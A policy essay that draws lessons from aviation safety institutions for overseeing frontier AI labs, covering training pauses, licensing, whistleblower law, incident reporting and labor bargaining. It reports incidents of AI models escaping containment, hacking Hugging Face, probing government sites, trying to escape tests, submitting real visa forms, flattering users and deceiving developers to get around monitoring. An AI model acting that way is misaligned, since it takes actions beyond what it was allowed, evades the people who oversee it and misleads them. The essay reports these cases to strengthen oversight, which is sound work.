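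AIR21 also covers flight attendants, mechanics and many contractors, so workers don't need a pilot's license to be protected, but they do need a safety rule they can cite.

### Who can halt a training run

AI companies sometimes stop training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) were still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

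OpenAI has since specified who can veto a training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The journalist 卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. An employee writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the team's safety argument. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then review the argument, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

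OpenAI's rule closely resembles an airline's dispatch release, because any one of several people can stop the run. Like them, the captain and the dispatcher work for the company they can refuse. But the airline cannot change the federal rule that gives them this power, whereas OpenAI wrote its own rule and can rewrite it. The chief executive can also replace a head of safety who uses the veto too often. An ordinary engineer has no veto, and even if she writes a convincing dissent report, she needs a vice president to agree with it.

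Staff have even less power under OpenAI's older rules, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

As far as the published rules show, no individual at OpenAI has authority over a training run that management cannot override. The nearest thing is the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time. Its members are not part of the management they oversee, so they are harder to pressure, but they are also not there when a test goes wrong and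 mostly know only what OpenAI's staff tell them.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They have an obvious interest in saying so. But if they are right, the people with the power to halt a release may not hear about reasons to do so.

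According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can now also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The faster cutoff is useful once somebody has decided to stop a job, but it doesn't settle who may make that decision.

Giving every engineer a captain's authority would not work. A flight has one captain, but several hundred people may work on a training run. If each of 300 people stopped the run once a year, it would stop on most days. On a run using 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a half-hour check like Luder's would cost $100,000, and a two-day investigation would cost $9.6 million unless the company used the chips for something else.

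A company could instead give one person on each shift the power to pause a run for up to two days, and let only the board's committee end the pause early. The person on shift would be close enough to the work to notice trouble, and a vice president could not restart the run early. Because the pause would last at most two days, a false alarm would not make the company fall behind its competitors.

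A model's release looks more like a takeoff, because it happens at a definite moment and the company loses less by waiting. But Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that stopping only at deployment may be too late. For example, thieves could steal a company's research ideas before it released anything. OpenAI's models did their hacking during a test, so a right to refuse a release would not have prevented it.

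### Why nobody could write the exam

The United States has tried to license software engineers. State boards license professional engineers, who sign off on structures such as bridges. In 2013, the national council that writes their exams added one for software. Only 81 people took the software exam in its first five sittings, and the council dropped it after a final sitting in April 2019.

The exam's failure is weaker evidence against licensing than it seems. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so hardly any programmers needed the license. Pilots might also skip their exams if airlines could hire them without a license. AI staff would probably not bother with a voluntary license either.

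A compulsory license would have to test an agreed body of knowledge. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought their field did not yet have one that could assure the public that software was safe. Frontier AI is even further from having one. An examiner can ask a pilot what ice does to a wing, and the correct answer has not changed in decades. But no AI researcher could fully explain how to prove that a model isn't behaving well merely because it has noticed the test. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Westover thinks that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe.

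Licensing could also work at AI labs, even though hundreds of people share the work on a model. Building a bridge takes a large team as well, and the law makes one licensed engineer answer for the design. After two walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licenses of two engineers who had approved a change that doubled the load on a crucial joint.

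A law could likewise require one licensed person to sign off on each AI release, but it would be harder to judge whether that person had done the job properly. The Missouri board could hold the engineers to a standard because it could calculate that the joint was too weak. After an AI disaster, the person who had signed might truthfully say that the model had passed every test anyone knew how to run. Taking away that person's license would then punish bad luck, and the next person in the job might refuse to sign anything.

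### Licensing companies, models or evaluators

Besides licensing people, the FAA certifies airlines, aircraft designs, factories and individual planes. Proposals for AI mostly cover companies or models rather than individual workers. In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license companies' most powerful AI projects. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for models, based on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, with independent examiners working inside the companies.

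Either approach could help staff to refuse unsafe work. If a model's hazard level required a containment test before training continued, an engineer who was told to skip it would be in much the same position as Luder. She would only have to convince her manager that the test was compulsory and nobody had done it, not that the model was dangerous.

Evaluators are the best candidates for a personal license, because their work is narrower than a researcher's. An exam could check whether they can run an agreed set of tests competently and report the results honestly, even if nobody is sure that the tests are good enough. An evaluator who hid a bad result could lose the right to work as an evaluator at any company, and a company could not replace a stubborn evaluator with a compliant one who had no license. But the public might take a licensed evaluator's signature to mean more than it does. Westover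 fears that outside reviews will let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", and licensing the reviewers would make that approval look more official.

Licenses also protect the people who already have them. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that US workers in licensed jobs earned about 18 percent more than comparable workers. Some of that premium may reflect better work, but some comes from keeping competitors out.

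The danger is greater in AI because most people who could write an exam work for a few companies and would naturally ask about the methods their own companies use. If candidates also needed a year's experience on a frontier training run, only those companies could provide it, and a university that wanted a licensed researcher would have to hire one from them.

Licensing companies has a similar drawback. A company with thousands of employees can spare 50 for paperwork, but a startup of 30 people cannot. OpenAI's chief executive once asked for licenses, but the company now says in a policy statement that it wants a federal framework that avoids "entrenching incumbents". Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies until they grow. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

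### Protection for AI staff who speak up

The law has moved faster to protect staff who warn about a danger than to give them the power to stop it. SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. The European Union's whistleblower rules now cover breaches of its AI Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Neither chamber of Congress appears to have passed it by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3.

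| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 USC 42121 (AIR21) | Workers at airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | A suspected violation of aviation safety rules | In force since 2000 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
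| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Extended to the AI Act in August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, and serious dangers the company has failed to address | Not passed |

SB 53 copies the most useful part of the airline law, its burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must tell them every month what the company is doing in response.

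But the law covers few people and only extreme dangers. An engineer who maintains the customer app may not count as someone who manages the risk of critical incidents, even if she spots the problem. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The 50 deaths in the Colgan crash would, on their own, fall just short of that threshold.

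The law also covers only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to an outside safety organization. The three employees fired by OpenAI wrote that safety staff there rely on close collaboration with outside experts. SB 53 would probably not protect an employee fired for telling such an expert too much, however serious the danger was.

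The European rules protect a wider group of people and let staff go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. However, an engineer in San Francisco who reported her employer to Brussels would probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

None of these AI laws expressly protects an employee who refuses to do something dangerous, but California's labor code might. It forbids employers from punishing people who refuse to take part in breaking a law or regulation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An engineer who refused to help skip a test promised in the framework could therefore argue, much as Luder did, that her employer had told her to break its own safety rules and thus the law. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in court.

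Companies have some control over how far that argument could go. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the California and EU laws, but it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements. An employee who refused to break a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework might have no legal violation to point to. A company can also weaken the framework it publishes under SB 53, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Continental could not have made its turbulence rule optional so easily, because airlines are also subject to the FAA.

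The federal bill would help most with dangers that break no rule, which are common in a field with so few rules. It would also let employees take their case to federal court if the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide. AIR21 doesn't give airline workers that option, which might have helped Luder.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

A company can also discourage its staff from speaking by putting a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to speak badly of it, in their contracts. Liguori told Steinhorn that "criticism is not disparagement." According to Steinhorn, Liguori looked into the other frontier labs and found none with a clause as restrictive as DeepMind's, which lasts for life.

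Whistleblower laws override part of such a clause. In Britain, where Liguori worked, a contract cannot stop workers from making legally protected disclosures, including reports that somebody's safety is in danger. SB 53 likewise forbids contracts that prevent the reports it covers. So a DeepMind researcher could tell the proper authority about a failed safety test, whatever her contract said.

But a lot of useful criticism doesn't report a specific danger. A former researcher might tell a journalist that managers rushed every evaluation, or that she would not trust the company with a more powerful model. Whistleblower law would often not protect her if the company sued over these opinions, even though they are what a job applicant or a member of Parliament would most like to hear from her.

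Pilots can avoid this problem because ALPA can criticize an airline in its own name, so no individual pilot has to. DeepMind's staff have no such organization yet. The amendment the company is considering would matter most to people who have already left, since they could not vote for a union or benefit from its contract. Many of them also still know what happened in tests the public has never heard about.

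## Visible crashes, independent investigators and confidential reports

An airline cannot hide a crash the way an AI company can keep a bad test result to itself. A crash kills people, leaves wreckage that anyone can photograph, and usually brings government investigators within a day. A pilot union that has spent years asking for a safety rule can then point to an event that nobody disputes.

AI staff have had nothing comparable to point to. The failures at their companies have mostly been near misses, and the companies hold most of the evidence. New laws require companies to report some incidents, but none provides for an independent investigator or gives staff a role in finding the cause. Even in aviation, a crash doesn't guarantee reform, as the 2025 collision near Washington has shown.

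### Why a crash strengthens a union's argument

US regulations define an aircraft accident as an event between the first person boarding for a flight and the last one leaving, in which someone dies or suffers serious injury or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. The airline cannot decide whether an event counts as an accident, and it must notify the NTSB immediately if one occurs.

A crash also has a date, so anyone can check who gave a warning before it. If a union complains in March that a runway is badly lit and a plane misses that runway in June, the airline can hardly dismiss the complaint as a bargaining tactic. A researcher who warns that a model's containment is weak may be just as right, but there may never be an accident that confirms the warning.

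Airliners also carry two recorders that usually survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of measurements, such as the plane's altitude and the position of its controls, and the other stores the sounds in the cockpit. Neither the airline nor the union can edit the recordings.

Finally, the NTSB has little stake in who gets the blame, and federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and unions therefore have less to fear from the NTSB than from a court, though they still have reputations to protect.

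### How unions join an investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees to investigate about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, as well as about 500 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, according to its *The Party System*. It therefore invites other organizations to help as "parties". Guidance from the NTSB (2024) lists unions among the usual parties, along with the airline and the makers of the aircraft and its engines.

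Only the FAA has a right to take part in an NTSB investigation, under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces. Everyone else needs an invitation from the investigator in charge, who may choose only organizations that had some involvement in the accident and can supply qualified technical people. The NTSB form that parties sign describes participation as a privilege and excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone pursuing a lawsuit.

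The parties help gather facts, but the NTSB alone analyzes them and decides on the cause. Parties can send the NTSB their own proposed findings at the end.

A union is especially useful when another party would prefer a different explanation. In September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. Boeing thought the pilots might have pushed the wrong rudder pedal, while ALPA argued that the rudder had moved without their command. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had most likely turned the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. ALPA also had an interest in that conclusion, which cleared two of its members. The NTSB could use what both sides knew because neither ran the investigation.

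Francis notes that parties must also keep what they learn confidential until the final report comes out, which often takes more than a year. ISHN's *Pilots association is kicked out of NTSB's plane crash investigation* reports that public statements by the Independent Pilots Association, which represents pilots at UPS, led the NTSB to remove it from the investigation of a 2013 crash that had killed two UPS pilots. After the door plug of an Alaska Airlines jet blew out in January 2024, in an accident that ALPA also helped to investigate, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to its findings because an executive had discussed the case with reporters.

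This silence is awkward for an organization that also campaigns for safety rules, but transport unions evidently think it worth accepting. TTD, a federation of 32 such unions, calls the party process "a tremendous success". AI staff who wanted a similar role in investigations would have to give up commenting on an incident when the public was paying attention.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

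A 1974 crash showed why a warning from one airline's pilots needs to reach pilots at other airlines. On December 1, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

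The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Suppose a captain mishears an instruction and taxis onto a runway without permission, but nobody is hurt. She describes the mistake on a NASA form, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone her with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a misleading sign, they alert whoever can fix it. Then they remove anything that could identify her from the report and send back the strip with her name, stamped with the date. The anonymized report may go into a database that anyone can search.

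The stamped strip is her protection. If the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license as long as she can prove that she filed the report within 10 days. There are conditions:

- The mistake was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

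A separate rule stops the FAA from using the NASA report itself against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it began. These counts can't be used to measure how often something goes wrong, since one airport may produce more reports than another simply because its pilots are more conscientious. But a single good report can reveal a hazard that nobody was tracking.

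AI staff would get little from the immunity, since they have no license for a regulator to suspend. They are more afraid of their employer, so removing their names from reports would matter more. But it is harder to keep a reporter anonymous at an AI company. A report about a landing at Dulles could come from any of thousands of pilots, but if only four people saw a particular test, a description of it might identify the author.

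### The Aviation Safety Action Program

Unlike NASA's analysts, the people who receive reports through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) can send a pilot for training or order an airline to change its procedures. American Airlines pioneered ASAP in the 1990s. Each airline that wants its own program signs an agreement with the FAA and usually with the union.

The captain who taxied onto the runway would normally send her ASAP report within about a day of finishing work. A committee of three people, one each from the airline, the FAA and the union, then reviews it. They first check that it qualifies. Reports involving crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsehood or an intentional disregard for safety are excluded. Then they work out what went wrong and what to do about it. They might ask the captain to take extra training, or ask the airport to repaint a confusing line.

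The committee decides by consensus, which means each member must be able to accept the outcome. If they can't agree, the FAA's representative decides. Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA will generally not penalize the pilot, and the airline agrees not to use the report to discipline her. She can lose this protection if she refuses the training.

The union's representative can explain why a sensible pilot might have made the mistake and object if the airline seems to be using reports against people. Perhaps more importantly, pilots are more likely to file reports if their own union tells them the program is safe.

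ASAP has no public total comparable to NASA's because the airlines hold the reports. But many airlines forward copies to NASA, and these make up a large share of the 100,000 reports that ASRS receives each year.

A union can also cause a reporting program to end. By the end of 2008, the pilots' programs at American, Delta and Comair had lapsed because of disputes between unions and management over discipline. American and Delta later restarted theirs, but in the meantime the disputes had cut off information about unrelated hazards.

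An AI company that copied this committee today could fill only one of the three seats, its own, because no regulator has a role like the FAA's and the staff have no union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's response plan lets employees, users and automated monitoring flag an incident, and a company team then looks for the cause. That could work well, but an employee who thinks the team has played down her report has no representative on it.

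### The collision near Washington

Safety reports help only if the people who receive them act on them. The January 2025 collision between PSA Flight 5342 and an Army helicopter, near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB soon found that airliners and helicopters had been passing close to each other there for years. It counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when they came within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots had described some of these encounters in voluntary reports.

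The FAA could have looked at this information at any time. In January 2026, the NTSB blamed the collision on the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly so near the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes. It also blamed the agency's failure to review data and act on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

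The crash drew attention, but it led to only some of the changes the NTSB wanted. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). In September 2026, it called the FAA's responses to 11 of those 33 unacceptable, a label it uses when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long.

The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them and can sound an alert. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Reuters that it could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not said whether it would require the equipment. Its administrator said the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Senate passed one bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in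 the House. The House passed its own bill by 396 to 10. Neither had become law by mid-September.

The FAA has done some of what the NTSB asked. It issued a directive to keep planes and helicopters apart, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and started on six more. But an important recommendation is still unsettled after 20 months, despite 67 deaths, a clear finding of cause and nearly unanimous votes in both chambers of Congress. AI staff should therefore not assume that one visible disaster would get them the rules they want.

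Unions can still use the NTSB's work in their campaigns, because anyone can read the 33 recommendations, see which 11 responses the board rejected and ask a member of Congress about them. An AI researcher who wants to know whether a company fixed the faults behind its last incident usually has to rely on what the company says.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet, which its training environment was supposed to prevent. It reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models more widely until October 1.

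OpenAI published a fair amount about its own mistakes. It said its safety case, the formal argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the model kept running for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the automatic shutdown had failed, which the company would have left out if it had only wanted to look good.

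But OpenAI investigated itself, and no outside investigator seems to have published a check of the September incident against the company's records. The public can therefore learn that the shutdown failed, but not whether an engineer had warned that it might. Employees must have done most of the investigating, since they built the system, but management chose who took part and what to publish. As far as the published accounts show, no staff representative had a formal role in the investigation.

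In the same week, two accounts of another incident differed, and there was no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates air accidents, to settle the matter. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer, and that it warned the agencies involved. Transluce, an independent organization that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence of impact.

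Outside investigators looked more closely at the July hack of Hugging Face. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days investigating and read over a thousand transcripts from OpenAI, according to Reed (2026), in *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation*. The scrutiny was real, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and in six days three people could look at only part of what tens of thousands of agents had done.

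AI employees' most visible collective response to the July hack was a petition. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) reported on it the day after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out. A pilot union would have both lobbied the government and sent trained people to help find the cause.

### What would count as an AI crash

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 incidents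 even if nothing went wrong outside the test.

Those incidents are more like the reports NASA receives than like crashes. The hard part is deciding which ones were nearly crashes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in two separate months. The department processed none. The same mistake with a form for transferring money could have been expensive.

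The FAA says two planes nearly collided if they passed within 500 feet of each other. AI researchers have no such measure, so they could reasonably disagree about whether the visa applications were a warning of something much worse or just a nuisance.

Slow harms are even harder to detect, because no single event marks them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch, but it had gone ahead because its formal tests and a trial with users looked good. If the flattery had been a little subtler, it might have made millions of people somewhat worse at judging their own plans without anyone noticing a failure. Confidential reporting programs are good at collecting concerns like those the testers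 had.

Some causes are also difficult to reproduce. A model given the same instructions twice may act differently, and the websites it visited may have changed in the meantime. In aviation, the NTSB could not at first determine why a United Airlines 737 crashed in Colorado Springs in 1991. It worked out the likely cause only after the USAir crash near Pittsburgh and a similar loss of control in 1996, when the crew survived to describe it. An AI investigator might likewise need to compare several similar incidents, possibly from competing companies that don't share their records.

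The most serious difference between aviation and AI is the evidence available. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, says the public learned of recent incidents through outside researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI companies' own disclosures. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the July hack because it was the victim. If a model misbehaves entirely inside the company that built it, there may be no outside victim whose records could be compared with the company's.

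One solution would be for a regulator to define an AI crash as any case in which a model did something its developer had formally said it could not do, even if no harm resulted. The September incident would qualify, because OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. But a company could reduce its number of crashes by promising less, so the regulator would also have to set some minimum promises.

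### What companies have to report now

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
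- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Three of the four require that harm has already occurred, and the fourth requires a difficult judgment. New York's RAISE Act will use a similar definition but a shorter deadline, and it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations does. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines.

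| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Duty to report since August 2, 2025; EU can enforce it since August 2, 2026 |

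State officials said the July hack did not meet California's threshold, according to GovAI, even though hundreds of AI agents had worked together to break into another company. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The September incident probably fell below California's threshold too, since nobody was hurt. Even if it had qualified, OpenAI could have filed its report on October 5, four days after the pause ended.

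These duties are still useful because a government that receives such reports can notice when two companies have the same problem. California also has to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. But the company writes the report, and the employees who saw the incident have no right to read it or add to it, though whistleblower law might protect them if they complain that the report is misleading.

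The federal government has so far relied on demands and advice. Hoefer reports that in October 2026, the White House's new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Companies that want government contracts may well comply, but Congress has not yet written these demands into law.

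### Proposals for an AI investigator

After the July hack, several experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes the warning that "luck is no substitute for the law". In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

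The United States had a similar board for cyberattacks until January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members. The board showed it was willing to criticize a powerful company in 2024, when it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese hack of government email. But it could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. An AI board with the same weaknesses would depend heavily on companies' cooperation to do good work.

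Another approach is to have outsiders in place before anything goes wrong. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators continuous access much like an employee's, with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear ways to escalate a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before a model's release could not have caught the July incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and hopes to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

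OpenAI began a trial in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months and has the right to explain publicly what it could not examine (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the program appears much more restrictive.

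The trial could matter to staff because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes discussions with employees among its protocols. An engineer could then tell an outsider about a weak safeguard in a company-approved meeting instead of risking her job. But OpenAI agreed to these terms voluntarily and could decline to renew them once the trial ends.

A real investigator could go further by copying the party system and inviting the AI company, the victim and a staff organization to supply experts after an incident like the July hack. The staff organization would need trained people who understood the company's systems and a promise that management could not punish them for what they told the investigator, but it wouldn't need the power to bargain or strike.

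### Whether logs are better than wreckage

Investigators of AI incidents might have more complete records than the NTSB, which would make their job easier. Investigators of the Alaska Airlines door plug accident never heard what the pilots said when the plug blew out, because the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and had recorded over that part. An AI company can store every instruction a model received and every action it took, along with much of the reasoning it wrote out. The USAir investigation took more than four years, while METR's team learned a good deal about the July hack in six days.

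Investigators of an AI incident can also run the same model again, while crash investigators cannot repeat a flight with a crew that died. If the model tries to escape in 1.5 percent of runs, 200 repetitions give about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. Repetition works less well for rare behavior. If the model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, investigators would need about 300,000 repetitions for the same chance, and they would have to recreate the original conditions closely enough for the behavior to appear.

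Logs can also mislead, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behavior. Apollo plans to study at OpenAI whether reasoning about subverting controls would be detectable. Even a complete log might not show why a model's training had made it behave as it did.

Still, the optimists are probably right that the evidence about many AI failures could be better than for most crashes. But the company decides which logs to keep and who may read them. An airline has to preserve the recorders after an accident and give them to the NTSB. A law that made AI companies preserve their logs after an incident and let an investigator choose which ones to read would remove much of this obstacle.

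Such a law would carry a risk for staff, because the logs record what people do as well as what models do. An investigator studying the two and a half hours after OpenAI's alarm went off might see which engineer was on duty, what she tried and whether she had ignored an earlier alert. Airline pilots faced a similar problem when airlines began to analyze data from routine flights. At many airlines, pilots accepted the analysis on the condition that only a gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, could connect a flight to its crew.

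## What labor law lets staff bargain over and strike about

Pilots could insist on that gatekeeper because US law obliges an airline to negotiate with their union. AI staff also have the right to form a union, and American law protects many of them when they complain together, even without a union. But neither American nor British law would make a company negotiate over whether to release a model or whom to sell it to. Staff would have to win concessions on those decisions by offering something in exchange or by striking, and the two countries treat strikes very differently.

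Staff at Google DeepMind in London have come closest to having a recognized union at a frontier AI company. In November 2026, they applied for a ballot that could give them the first one.

### Two American labor laws

US pilots come under the Railway Labor Act. It treats all of an airline's pilots as one group and keeps an old contract in force until the two sides agree on a new one. Pilots can strike over a new contract only after federal mediators give up and a 30-day cooling-off period ends, and the president can sometimes delay a strike further. AI staff come under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), so they could organize a single office and, if no contract forbade it, strike much sooner.

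The National Labor Relations Board enforces the NLRA. It runs union elections and hears complaints against employers and unions.

### What an American company must negotiate

Once most of the voters in a group of workers choose a union, the employer has to negotiate with it over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects of bargaining. The employer may refuse to discuss other matters, and a union breaks the law if it holds up a contract to insist on them. The mandatory category is broad. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that it included the price of food in a Ford factory's cafeteria.

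An AI lab probably doesn't have to bargain with a union over a decision to release a model. The leading case, *First National Maintenance* (1981), concerned a company that cleaned a nursing home in Brooklyn. After a dispute with the home over a fee, the company dropped the contract and dismissed the 35 people who worked there, without negotiating with the union they had just chosen. The Supreme Court sided with the company, saying an employer has to negotiate over a decision like that only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. It said unions had even less claim to bargain over choices about financing, advertising and "product type and design", because these affect jobs only indirectly.

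A union could get further by asking for changes to its members' own work. Suppose a company's evaluators want a promise that nobody will be disciplined for reporting a bad test result, and at least three weeks to test each new model. Discipline is a mandatory subject, so the company would have to negotiate over the promise. The three weeks are harder to classify, because the evaluators would call them a limit on workload and the company would call them a delay to its product. It's uncertain which side the labor board would take.

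Hollywood's screenwriters used this approach in 2023. They won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI, though it does not ban studios from using AI themselves.

The company must also negotiate over the effects of decisions it can make alone. If a rushed launch would keep engineers on call for ten nights in a row, the union could demand extra pay, rest or more staff. That might make rushing less attractive to management, though it could still go ahead.

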